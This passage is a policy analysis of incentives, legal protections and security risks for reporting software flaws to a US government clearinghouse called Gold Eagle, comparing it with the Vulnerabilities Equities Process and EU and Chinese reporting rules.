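A water plant can get a warning before attacks begin only if whoever found the flaw reports it. Reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary, so the scheme depends on companies deciding that a report is worth the trouble. For many companies, reporting isn't worth the trouble, even when the group as a whole would benefit.

### One report, with invented numbers

Suppose 100 companies belong to a clearinghouse, and one of them finds a flaw in software they all run. Reporting the flaw costs that company $50,000, made up of $15,000 in staff time and $35,000 in expected legal costs. The report saves each member, including the sender, $2,000.

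If a report costs its sender $50,000 and saves each of 100 members $2,000, the members save $200,000 in total and the group gains $150,000 after the sender's costs. But the sender loses $48,000. If every member sent one such report, each would gain $150,000. A member could gain $198,000 by sending nothing and reading the other 99 reports, a practice economists call free riding.

| Invented arrangement | Result for a company that sends one report |
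|---|---|
| No inducement | Loses $48,000 |
| Complete legal protection | Loses $13,000 |
| Only contributors receive reports, and 20 members send one each | Loses $10,000 |
| Only contributors receive reports, and all 100 members send one each | Gains $150,000 |
| The other 99 members refund the sender's loss | Breaks even |

Legal protection removes the largest cost and is cheap for the government, but injured customers may pay for it, since part of the $35,000 could be compensation they would otherwise have won. Protection also doesn't reduce the staff time. Steptoe advises companies to decide in advance who may report a flaw to Gold Eagle, who responds to its alerts and when to involve lawyers, all of which takes work before anyone sends a report.

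Sharing reports only with companies that contribute them works well in a large scheme but badly in a new one. In the example, a company needs to receive at least 25 reports in return for its own for joining to be worthwhile, so no company wants to be among the first. The rule also excludes the town waterworks, which needs the warnings most but has no reports to offer.

Refunding the sender would cost each of the other members about $485 and leave each about $1,515 better off. The money would be hard to collect, because every member would rather the others paid. If the government paid instead, 1,000 reports a year would cost it $48 million, but the June order provided no money. Payment can also attract worthless reports, as curl's maintainers have found.

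The result also depends on a company's size. A company thirty times as large as the average member might save $60,000 from its own report and would send it without any incentive. That may be one reason large banks and technology companies founded Akrites and Athena. AI developers also have an easier choice, since they mostly report flaws in other people's code and get some good publicity for it. The example best fits a bank, utility or manufacturer that has found a flaw in its own systems.

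### What the 2015 sharing law protects

The US government relies mainly on legal protection, most of it from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Lawyers usually call the act "CISA 2015", but it did not create the agency CISA, which was founded three years later.

The law protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify a threat. The statute's examples include security vulnerabilities, methods of exploiting them and the harm done by an incident. A defensive measure is a technique or tool that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability on a computer system. A technique or tool that damages or breaks into someone else's system without consent doesn't count.

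The missing length check in the volunteer's library would therefore qualify as an indicator, and the firewall rule that blocks overlong messages would qualify as a defensive measure. This holds whether a person or a model found the flaw. But only "necessary" information is covered, so a company that attaches the entire source code of its billing program, when one faulty function would do, may have no protection for the rest. Protection is also less clear for an unchecked candidate that turns out not to be a vulnerability, and companies that report in bulk may send many of those.

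Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) summarizes the main protections. The statute attaches limits to each of them.

| Risk to the company | Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit over the sharing | Courts must dismiss it | The company must have followed the law's procedures |
| A public-records request | Government bodies must withhold the shared information | The protection doesn't cover the same facts obtained elsewhere |
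| An antitrust claim | Competitors may exchange indicators and defensive measures | They still can't fix prices or divide up markets |
| Action by a regulator | Agencies can't use the shared information against a company's lawful activities | They can use it to inform cybersecurity rules |
| Loss of legal privilege or trade secrets | Sharing with the government doesn't waive them | The company must mark proprietary information as such |

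The company must share for a cybersecurity purpose, and it must first remove any personal information that it knows is there and that is not directly related to the threat.

To be protected from lawsuits, a company that sends an indicator to the federal government by email, web form or automated feed must generally also use the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. This could matter a good deal for Gold Eagle because Treasury, which leads it, is not part of that department, although CISA is. The President can approve a second channel at another civilian agency, but not at the Pentagon or the NSA. Officials have not said publicly which of Gold Eagle's ways of receiving reports meet this condition. A cautious bank would probably send its report through CISA and ask for written confirmation.

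The law also limits what the government can offer in return. It gives no federal agency permission to withhold threat indicators from a company that sends none, or to make sending them a condition of a grant or contract. Athena can reserve early fixes for its members, but Gold Eagle would have trouble doing the same under this law. This helps a small waterworks, which can receive warnings even if it has nothing to offer in return, but it removes the incentive that produced the best result in the example.

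### A bank reports its own flaw

Two days after the launch, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) relayed a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. To gauge that risk, suppose a bank finds a flaw in its own payment software on 1 March and reports it on 5 March. Thieves use the flaw on 1 May, and the bank fixes it on 1 June.

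The bank would worry first about its regulator. Treasury leads the clearinghouse and also contains the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and could penalize the one that sent the report. The 2015 sharing law bars regulators from using the report against the bank's lawful activities, but an examiner who finds the same flaw in the bank's own records can act on it. The bank and its regulator might also disagree about whether running the flawed software for three months was lawful.

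Regulators' expectations are also rising. New York's Department of Financial Services has advised the companies it regulates to review whether they need to detect and fix flaws faster, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Such a regulator might consider three months slow, whether or not the bank had told Gold Eagle.

The other worry is that customers will sue. A court must dismiss a claim that the bank was wrong to share the flaw, but not a claim that it was careless to leave the flaw open from March to May. Customers couldn't get the report through a records request, but they could ask in court for the bank's internal records, and the engineers' notes from 1 March would probably show when the bank learned of the flaw. The report adds one more dated document to records that mostly exist already.

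Shane Barney, a former federal security official who now works for Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network software, shows the risks of deciding when to share sensitive information. The US securities regulator sued SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023, relying partly on what employees had written internally about weak security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the regulator dropped the rest in 2025. A lawyer who followed the case may advise clients to put less in writing, even though it didn't depend on a report to a clearinghouse.

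The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 offers some further protection. A company can give the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of infrastructure and ask in writing for it to be protected. If the company acts in good faith, nobody may use that submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. Unlike the 2015 law, this one has no expiry date. But it doesn't protect the bank's own copies of the same facts, and officials have not explained whether a bulk report to Gold Eagle could qualify.

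The law firm Wiley Rein suggests that contracts with participants could protect them where the statutes don't. A contract between Treasury and a bank might settle how Treasury handles a report, but it can't stop a lawsuit by customers who never signed it.

The lawyer's warning therefore seems overstated for a bank that fixes its flaws quickly, but it is more reasonable for one that expects to leave a flaw open for months. Outside help would be most valuable for those flaws. Barney similarly told the same outlet that companies may hesitate most over a flaw that has no fix. He wants Congress to add protections for companies that report themselves.

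Staying out may also carry a risk. Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) warns banks that regulators may eventually take an interest in whether they participate, or at least whether they consider the clearinghouse's information. A bank that does neither could then face questions, even though participation is voluntary.

### Two lapses and three extensions

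These protections have depended on short extensions since Congress let the sharing law's original ten-year term run out on 30 September 2025. The law lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Both times Congress revived it in a bill to fund the government.

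A third extension avoided another lapse in the autumn. MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 90 to 6 in August for a stopgap bill that ran to 11 December. The House agreed in September.

During the lapses, companies could still share information, but without the law's protection for anything newly shared. Law firms describe the February renewal differently. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) says it applied retroactively from the original expiry. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) says only that Congress changed the end date and left the definitions and conditions unchanged. Either way, a company deciding whether to report a flaw in October 2025 could not have known whether Congress would protect that report later.

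The lapses seem to have done little visible damage. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) describes the first one's effect on sharing as limited. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, said he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. But he also said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more.

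That second effect matters more for Gold Eagle. Companies that have exchanged information for ten years have contracts, habits and people they trust, so they can get through a six-week gap. A new clearinghouse has to persuade companies to start sharing information. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, argues more broadly that repeated expiries and stopgaps undermine the certainty that companies need.

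Industry groups went further in a July letter to House leaders, writing that the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depended on the law's protections and was "fundamentally at risk" without them, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The groups have an interest in keeping their members' legal protection, and the evidence from the lapses suggests a smaller risk than their letter describes. Still, if they describe the administration's view correctly, officials launched a permanent program that depended on legal protections due to expire eleven weeks later.

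### Section 1706 and Senator Paul

The most likely route to a long renewal is section 1706 of the House's annual defense bill, which would extend the law through 2035. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the section would also define artificial intelligence and critical infrastructure, update the procedures for sharing, and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. The government would have to maintain the ability to share indicators in real time and to offer voluntary technical help to those who use them. That help could be useful to a small utility that may not know what to do with an indicator, but providing it would require staff and money.

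The House passed the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The close vote is little evidence of how members viewed the sharing law, because the bill also covers more than a trillion dollars of defense spending. In the Senate, Democrats had blocked debate on its defense bill on 14 July over military action against Iran and the bill's total spending. Riley, in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*, reports that 35 industry groups, including the main associations of bankers and electricity companies, asked negotiators on 1 November to keep the section on the sharing law.

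Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is the main opponent of a long renewal. He wants to add an amendment that would stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, and told Roll Call that he would support renewal if Congress adopted the amendment. He objects to how officials, including some at CISA, dealt with posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

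Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, answers that Paul has confused the sharing law with the agency that has the same abbreviation. He and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, have pushed to renew the law for ten years without changes. Peters is right that the law covers technical threat information and gives nobody power over what people post. But because most senators want to renew it, Paul can try to attach an unrelated amendment that might not pass by itself, and as chairman he has been able to hold up the committee's own bills.

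His position will weaken in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate and the committee chair. Peters is retiring, and Roll Call described his replacement as the committee's leading Democrat as uncertain. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who is next in seniority, co-sponsored Peters's bill for a ten-year extension without changes. If Congress passes only another short extension this month, the prospects for a long one should improve soon afterward.

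As of 4 December, the law is due to expire in one week. On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step on a bill that would fund the government beyond 11 December and might also include the defense bill. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*, reports that negotiators were still working on the text, that Thune thought it might be released over the weekend, and that the votes would follow the next week. Until the text is released, nobody outside the talks can tell whether section 1706 has been kept.

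Thune sounded fairly hopeful about the defense bill. Two weeks earlier, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) had called the bill's future uncertain, mainly because the parties disagreed about total spending and Iran. Either dispute could delay the sharing law's renewal, even though neither is about software flaws.

### An old law and new threats

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) brought together experts from government, industry and universities for its report *AI and Cybersecurity* (20 November 2026). Several of them named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as important problems. The report's 16 policy options include improving the sharing of threat information and making cybersecurity requirements consistent. GAO doesn't recommend any option over the others.

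Bureaucracy Times reports that the experts saw uncertainty about liability as a major reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools, and that the option on sharing includes long-term legal protection. The experts also thought companies had trouble reporting AI-specific threats under a law that predates generative AI. GAO didn't mention that the law was due to expire in three weeks, which would have made the experts' point more urgent.

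The law's age matters little for the water plant's library, because a missing length check is the same kind of flaw as it was in 2015. The law fits attacks on the models themselves less well. Daniel's example is distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update, and he suggests a medium-term renewal to give lawmakers time to write one. That is a sensible compromise, although a company deciding now about an ordinary software flaw would gain more from ten years of certainty than from better definitions.

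### Who takes part

The confirmed participants in Gold Eagle are the agencies that run it and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The participating companies were still undisclosed on 4 December. SC Media had some reason to expect Anthropic to be among them, because Anthropic had promised federal officials early access to threat information.

Some participants may have good reasons to keep their membership secret. A utility that advertises it might face questions about which flaws it has reported. But in the invented example, a company needs to know whether at least 25 others will contribute before it can decide whether joining is worthwhile. Officials could help by publishing how many companies from each sector have joined, without naming them.

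AI developers can also share information with one another without involving the government. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June that the forum runs a private channel for information about AI capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats. Meserole (2026) presents this work as preparation for the models that have now arrived. Members may cooperate faster through such a channel because they already know one another, but a company outside the forum, such as a pump manufacturer, gets the information only if a member decides to pass it on.

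### Meetings in private

Companies and agencies also need to talk about what the reports mean. From 2006 until March 2025 they could do so through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. Federal law normally requires groups that jointly advise an agency to announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep public records. The council was exempt, so a power company could privately discuss a weakness in its equipment with rivals and officials.

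After the Department of Homeland Security ended the council, a company could still call CISA or send it a threat indicator under the 2015 sharing law. But it became harder for a whole sector to meet with several agencies and agree on advice, such as which pump controllers to fix first. Although the sharing law protects a report about one flaw, it doesn't exempt a standing advisory group from open-meeting rules.

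CISA's replacement forum, ANCHOR-CI, arrived about 16 months later, so officials planned Gold Eagle with no such forum for consulting operators. The new framework can reconvene the same people fairly quickly, but they may take longer to trust that the department won't shut the forum down again.

### People the incentives barely reach

An independent researcher gets almost nothing from the arrangement in the example. She runs no plant, so her report doesn't save her $2,000, but she still spends time writing it. She may want public credit or a reward from the vendor. Reporting anonymously lowers her legal risk, but she gives up the credit and can't easily answer the vendor's questions.

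The sharing law covers individuals as well as companies, but it protects only the act of sharing a flaw, not how a researcher found it. Examining a downloaded copy of an open-source library is usually safe, while testing a hospital's live website without permission may break the federal anti-hacking law. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith research, but that doesn't stop the hospital from suing. The June order's instruction to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers could also make some careful researchers nervous.

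Legal protection does even less for the volunteer who maintains the library, because her main burden is the time that fixes take. Every valid report from Gold Eagle gives her more work, and the flaws are in her code whether or not she cooperates. Suppose a fix takes her 40 hours and her time is worth $100 an hour. The 100 members could pay the full $4,000 by giving $40 each, a small price for a saving of $2,000. Akrites does something similar when its members lend engineers to projects. Gold Eagle could do the same if the engineers promised in July write patches for volunteers. This would probably persuade more maintainers to cooperate than any change to the sharing law would.

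Foreign manufacturers are in a more awkward position. Siemens of Germany and Schneider Electric of France make controllers that run plants worldwide, including in the United States. A private foreign company can use the American sharing law, but one that a foreign government directs and controls can't. Even then, the law only stops lawsuits in American courts. If a private company warned American operators early and a German customer was attacked before being told, that customer could still sue in Germany.

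Such a manufacturer may also have reporting duties to its own government, and it has to consider what American intelligence agencies might do with an unpatched flaw. It could reasonably decide to finish the patch first and tell every country on the same day. Its American customers, including the water plant, would then get no private warning.

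## Who may hold and use flaws that are not yet fixed

When a manufacturer reports an unfixed flaw to a government, someone may steal the report before a patch is ready, or the government may use the flaw to spy. A clearinghouse can reduce these risks but not remove them, because it has to hold flaws while others fix them. The United States asks companies to report flaws voluntarily, while the European Union and China require some reports by law.

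### Why thieves want a central store

Spies and criminals normally have to find flaws one program at a time. If they stole a clearinghouse's files, they would have a list of flaws, with enough technical detail to reproduce each one and perhaps a working exploit written to check the report. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security told Cybersecurity Dive that such a collection is "a juicy target for adversaries" and asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand projects and companies if they could get everything in one place.

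The collection becomes more valuable to a thief as unfixed flaws accumulate. To break into a particular utility, the thief needs a flaw in something the utility runs. Suppose each flaw in the collection has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working there. With 100 flaws, the thief has about a 10% chance of having at least one that works. With 1,000 the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. Additional flaws are still useful after that, because an intrusion often takes several and a thief usually has more than one target.

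Attackers have broken into such stores before. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had read 185 restricted reports in the bug database for its Firefox browser, using a password that a privileged user had reused on another site. Fifty-three of the reports described severe flaws, and Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those when the intruder saw them. Mozilla believed that the intruder used one of the other ten to attack Firefox users.

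In October 2025, F5, which makes equipment that manages network traffic for large organizations, said government-backed hackers had stolen information about flaws it was still fixing. In January 2024, hackers got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans, though the agency found no evidence that they took any. CISA now hosts VINCE-NT, the case system that probably holds Gold Eagle's cases.

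### The November breach at Treasury

A breach at the Treasury drew attention because the department leads Gold Eagle. On 24 November 2026, its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, posted a notice that someone had gained unauthorized access to "a limited subset of its systems". FinCEN took some systems offline and gave banks more time to file.

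FinCEN did not say how the intruder got in, how long the intrusion lasted, who was responsible or whether any data had been taken or altered, according to CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*. The FBI, CISA and outside forensic examiners are investigating. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators had no evidence that the bureau's two main databases, which hold the banks' reports and records of who owns companies, were breached. No hackers had claimed the attack.

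The breach is weak evidence about the clearinghouse's own security, because no report links the breach to Gold Eagle and FinCEN handles financial records, not software flaws. But the Treasury had been breached before, and Greig notes that Chinese state-backed groups were accused of several other breaches in 2024 and 2025. A bank deciding whether to send the Treasury a description of a flaw in its payment software would reasonably consider that record.

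### Four safeguards and their price

The most effective protection is to keep the full description of a flaw with the vendor or maintainer who has to fix it. The clearinghouse would hold only a short entry with the product's name, the flaw's severity and a contact. Someone who stole the entry for the message-unpacking library would learn that the library has a serious flaw but would still have to find the missing length check, which might not take long with a good model.

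This arrangement would slow Gold Eagle's core work. Its software can't determine whether two reports describe the same missing check unless it has access to the code. An analyst would have to ask the maintainer, and if each answer took two days, three questions would use six days of a 45-day embargo.

Splitting access limits what an attacker can reach with one stolen password. An analyst could be allowed to see only the cases assigned to her, and could need a colleague's approval to open a working exploit. Getting that approval might take an hour on a weekday, but it could take a day on a holiday weekend, with attackers already using the flaw. The software that looks for duplicates also has to compare all the reports, so an attacker who took over its account could still read every one.

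A third option is to delete details quickly. If 1,000 reports arrive each month, a clearinghouse that keeps each for six months holds 6,000 at any time, while one that keeps each for 45 days holds 1,500. Deletion does little harm once vendors have fixed a flaw. After deleting the details of an unfixed flaw, the clearinghouse would have to ask for them again if a patch failed or a second vendor turned out to be affected.

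Logging takes almost no time but doesn't stop a theft by itself, so it works better with a limit on how many reports an account can open. If analysts normally open 20 reports a day, the system could block an account at 40 and alert a supervisor. A thief could stay under the limit, but stealing 5,000 reports at just under 40 a day would take about four months.

Luta Security recommends strict access control, planning for a breach, and a "zero trust" design, in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the network. A clearinghouse's breach plan would have to include a way to warn every affected maintainer at once and a decision about which mitigations to publish immediately. Otherwise, someone who stole the clearinghouse's list of unfixed flaws could exploit them while maintainers were still finding out which flaws were on it.

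SC Media reported that, at the launch, the administration had not said how it would protect the data. Officials appear to have disclosed none of the four safeguards for Gold Eagle since then, and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a law firm's account, still lists confidentiality among the matters companies should consider before taking part. Keeping the details secret is sensible because a published security plan would also help attackers, but officials could say how long they keep a report, or whether anyone outside the case can open it, without revealing much.

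A fairly large number of people may have access to unfixed flaws. They include CISA's staff and the clearinghouse's managers at other agencies. Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory also handle reports for CISA, and a laboratory sometimes tests a flaw's effects, according to Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026).

### How Washington decides what to keep

Governments also find flaws themselves, and sometimes keep them secret in order to spy. The US decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The Department of Homeland Security might want a flaw fixed because hospitals run the software, while the CIA might want to keep it secret because a foreign ministry runs the same software.

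An agency that finds a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five more to say whether they have an interest and whether they agree with the submitting agency's recommendation. If any disagree, the agencies have seven business days to resolve the dispute before the case goes to the Equities Review Board. The board has members from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Homeland Security, Defense, Commerce and the CIA. It tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

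The board considers four groups of questions. On defense, it asks how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. On intelligence and policing, it asks what the flaw could achieve and whether the agencies have another way to get the same result. The last two groups cover the possible damage to relations with companies and with allies if it came out that the government knew of the flaw. Under the charter, the board starts from the view that disclosure is usually in the national interest, and each year it reviews any flaw it has kept secret.

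The government sometimes has options between full disclosure and silence. It can publish a mitigation without describing the flaw, restrict how its own agencies use the flaw, or tell allied governments about it at a classified level.

Some flaws never reach the board. The charter exempts those that outside researchers report to get them fixed, and it lets agreements with private or foreign partners limit what the government may disclose. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* quotes a critic named Crocker, who called the exception for non-disclosure agreements problematic because such agreements are reportedly very common in the trade. An agency could buy a flaw from a dealer, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and avoid deciding whether to tell the vendor. Another commentator in the article praised the charter as a big step forward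 on transparency, and the public had indeed seen little of the process before.

Outsiders still can't judge how often the government chooses to disclose flaws. In an unclassified summary that became public in 2025, the intelligence director's office said agencies had disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, but it did not say how many they had kept.

### The case for keeping some

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the charter, gave the main argument for retention in a blog post quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). He argued that some flaws let the government watch "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". An intelligence agency that disclosed every flaw it found would soon have few ways to read the messages of terrorist groups or foreign spy services.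 Retaining a flaw also poses little risk to hospitals if only a foreign army uses the software.

The argument is weaker for widely used software. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and built a hacking tool around it. It lost control of the tool and warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attackers used it, causing the damage to English hospitals described earlier. The Washington Times (2017) reported that concern over the government's losses of hacking tools was part of the background to the charter's release that November. The agency may have had good reasons for keeping the flaw, but it did not protect the secret well enough.

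Retaining a flaw, like placing it under embargo, works only if nobody else finds it. In 2017, the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders found about 6% of a stock of secret flaws within a year, while researchers at Harvard estimated 15 to 20% for several widely used programs. A flaw has an 83% chance of staying secret for three years at a yearly rate of 6%, and a 51% chance at 20%. If frontier models raised the yearly rate to a hypothetical 50%, one flaw in eight would stay secret that long. In the other seven cases, the government would have left its own country's computers open to someone else.

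*Anthropic Mythos*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, predicts that AI models will expose many of the flaws that intelligence services hold. As companies patch them, the services will lose sources and rush to find replacements with their own AI. If that is right, the services will have a weaker case for keeping any one flaw, even though they will want new ones more.

In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel conclude that the process must change because of the coming volume of AI-found flaws. Daniel, of the Cyber Threat Alliance, was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator and used to be in charge of these decisions. Part of the problem is that a board of ten agencies can discuss a few dozen flaws a year with some care, but not thousands. Anthropic alone has reported over 5,000 in open-source software.

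### Could the NSA keep a flaw sent to Gold Eagle?

CISA states that reports it collects under its disclosure policy "are not subject to adjudication" in the equities process, so the board doesn't vote on whether to keep the flaws secret. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* says that qualifying Gold Eagle reports open cases under CISA's established disclosure standards. Together, these statements suggest that a flaw a company reports to Gold Eagle should go to the vendor and eventually to the public.

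But CISA wrote its policy before Gold Eagle existed, and officials don't appear to have said publicly that it covers everything the clearinghouse handles. The gap is clearest for flaws that Gold Eagle finds itself, which the June order tells it to look for in addition to receiving reports. CISA's wording includes flaws from the agency's own analysis, so a flaw that a CISA engineer found would probably be exempt, but one that a Pentagon engineer found while working for the clearinghouse might not be. That flaw would be new, not publicly known and in the government's hands, and the equities process was designed for flaws of that kind. It is also unclear what happens to reports that don't qualify as cases.

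The exemption also leaves open the possibility that an agency could exploit a flaw without keeping it secret for years. It could read a report on Monday, use the flaw to enter a foreign network on Wednesday and leave itself another way in. The vendor could still publish a patch on schedule six weeks later, and the agency would not have "retained" the flaw.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets agencies use information that companies share under it only for listed purposes, mainly protecting computer systems, preventing certain serious harms such as terrorist attacks, and prosecuting certain crimes. Using a reported flaw to read a foreign ministry's mail doesn't fit easily within that list. But the law also has Homeland Security pass threat indicators to other agencies, including the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so people with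 a motive to misuse a report may well see it. If the law expires on 11 December, its limits on use won't apply to new reports.

The public doesn't know how much the NSA sees of Gold Eagle's reports. The Treasury had to consult the agency's director when setting up the clearinghouse, and National Law Review lists the Department of War, which includes the NSA, among the three departments implementing the scheme. The agency is also apparently now using Mythos, a strong model from Anthropic, for offensive purposes, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*.

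That report can support either side. An agency with Mythos can find plenty of flaws without using companies' confidential reports, so it has less reason to risk a scandal that would end the voluntary scheme. But Gold Eagle's entries are already checked and ranked, perhaps with notes on who runs the software, which would save the NSA's hackers a lot of work. There is no public evidence that any agency has used a Gold Eagle report for hacking.

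A foreign manufacturer has little reason to rely on the government's good intentions. Officials could largely address this concern with a written rule that bars intelligence agencies from opening reports of unfixed flaws except to help defend against an attack, and with an independent inspector who reads the access logs. Under the rule, the NSA would lose some opportunities to use flaws, and the analysts would lose some help, because the NSA's defensive staff are among the people best able to judge how dangerous a flaw is.

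### Europe's duty to report flaws under attack

The European Union requires manufacturers to report a narrow group of flaws in their products, those that attackers are actively exploiting. The requirement is part of the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security rules for products with digital components, from baby monitors to pump controllers. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a patch or mitigation becoming available. The reports go through one platform to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and to a designated national response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU base.

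The act set 11 September 2026 as the start of this duty, and EU regulations apply on their set date without needing national laws. The date doesn't prove that the platform worked that day or that manufacturers used it. Most of the act's other requirements apply from December 2027.

More than 50 security experts had objected to an earlier draft in an open letter in October 2023. They feared that dozens of government bodies would gain access to a live list of unpatched flaws, that spies or criminals would steal it, and that governments would use it for surveillance. They also thought rushed reports would interfere with cooperation between researchers and vendors. They asked legislators to forbid any use of the reported flaws for intelligence, and to start the reporting deadline only once a fix was available.

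Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but limited what information is shared and with whom. The early warning needs little technical detail. The national team that receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts in countries where the product is on sale, but it can delay this on security grounds, for instance while a vendor is finishing a patch. In exceptional cases, even ENISA initially gets only a general description. Flaws found through good-faith research don't trigger the duty to report.

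These changes reduce the danger of theft fairly well, since fewer people hold the full details during the worst period. They do less to prevent official misuse, because the final act lacks the explicit ban that the experts wanted. Requiring reports only of flaws that attackers are already using does reduce that risk, since spies gain little by keeping such flaws secret and the victims need help quickly. In the example of the volunteer's library, the manufacturer of the water plant's controller would have to report the missing length check only after someone had used it in an attack.

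### China's 48 hours

China's rules on flaws in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The ministry passes reports to a police-run center and to China's national response team. People who find flaws may not normally publish them before a patch is ready, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's supplier.

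Other Chinese bodies can apparently see these reports. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the national response team shares flaws with partners that include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (the main civilian spy service) and a company that has worked with the Chinese military. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese groups' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the rules' first full year in force.

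Neither finding proves that hackers used a particular flaw because a company had reported it. Cary and Del Rosso show who had access, and Microsoft infers a cause from timing. A more direct case dates from 2018, before the rules, when a researcher won a Chinese hacking contest with an attack on the iPhone. Apple patched the flaw two months later, but by then someone was already using almost the same attack against Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in China. US officials concluded that the exploit had reached Chinese intelligence. Together, the evidence makes intelligence use likely, though its scale is unknown.

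| | Gold Eagle | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | Those that finders choose to report | Those under active attack | All that a company learns of in its own products |
| First deadline | None | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| First recipient | CISA and its partners | National response team and ENISA | Industry ministry |
| Position on intelligence use | Disclosure cases exempt from equities review | No explicit ban | Spy service reportedly has access |

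Mandatory reporting covers companies that wouldn't report under a voluntary scheme. The manufacturer in the earlier example that would lose $48,000 by reporting has to report anyway, and so do its competitors. But even a mandatory scheme covers only flaws that somebody knows about. Under China's rules, a company that looks harder for flaws takes on more duties, which gives it a reason to look less. The European duty has less of this effect because ordinary testing doesn't trigger it.

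The loss of trust is clearest in China's case. In late 2021 a researcher at Alibaba's cloud business found the Log4j flaw and privately told the American foundation that maintains the software, as is customary. The ministry suspended its partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. In 2025, after attacks on its SharePoint software raised suspicions of a leak, Microsoft stopped giving sample exploit code to members of its early-warning program in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. Chinese security companies now get less help protecting customers such as hospitals before an attack.

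### Flaws that cross borders

Governments that trust each other mostly share unfixed flaws case by case, through their national response teams. If a flawed, volunteer-maintained software library is inside a controller made in Osaka, CERT/CC can bring in its Japanese counterpart, JPCERT/CC, which knows whom to call at the manufacturer and can explain the problem in Japanese. Each team tells the companies in its own country, and the teams try to publish on the same day. This works well among people who have done it for years, but it was built to handle only dozens of cases at a time.

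The EU has a legal procedure for sharing some unfixed flaws among its members. The United States is not part of it, so an American utility that uses an affected controller may have to wait until the manufacturer or a European team decides to warn it. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA's partners on its July disclosure guidance include Japanese, Dutch and British agencies. The guidance should make the countries' disclosure practices more alike, but it doesn't give them a channel for sharing flaws.

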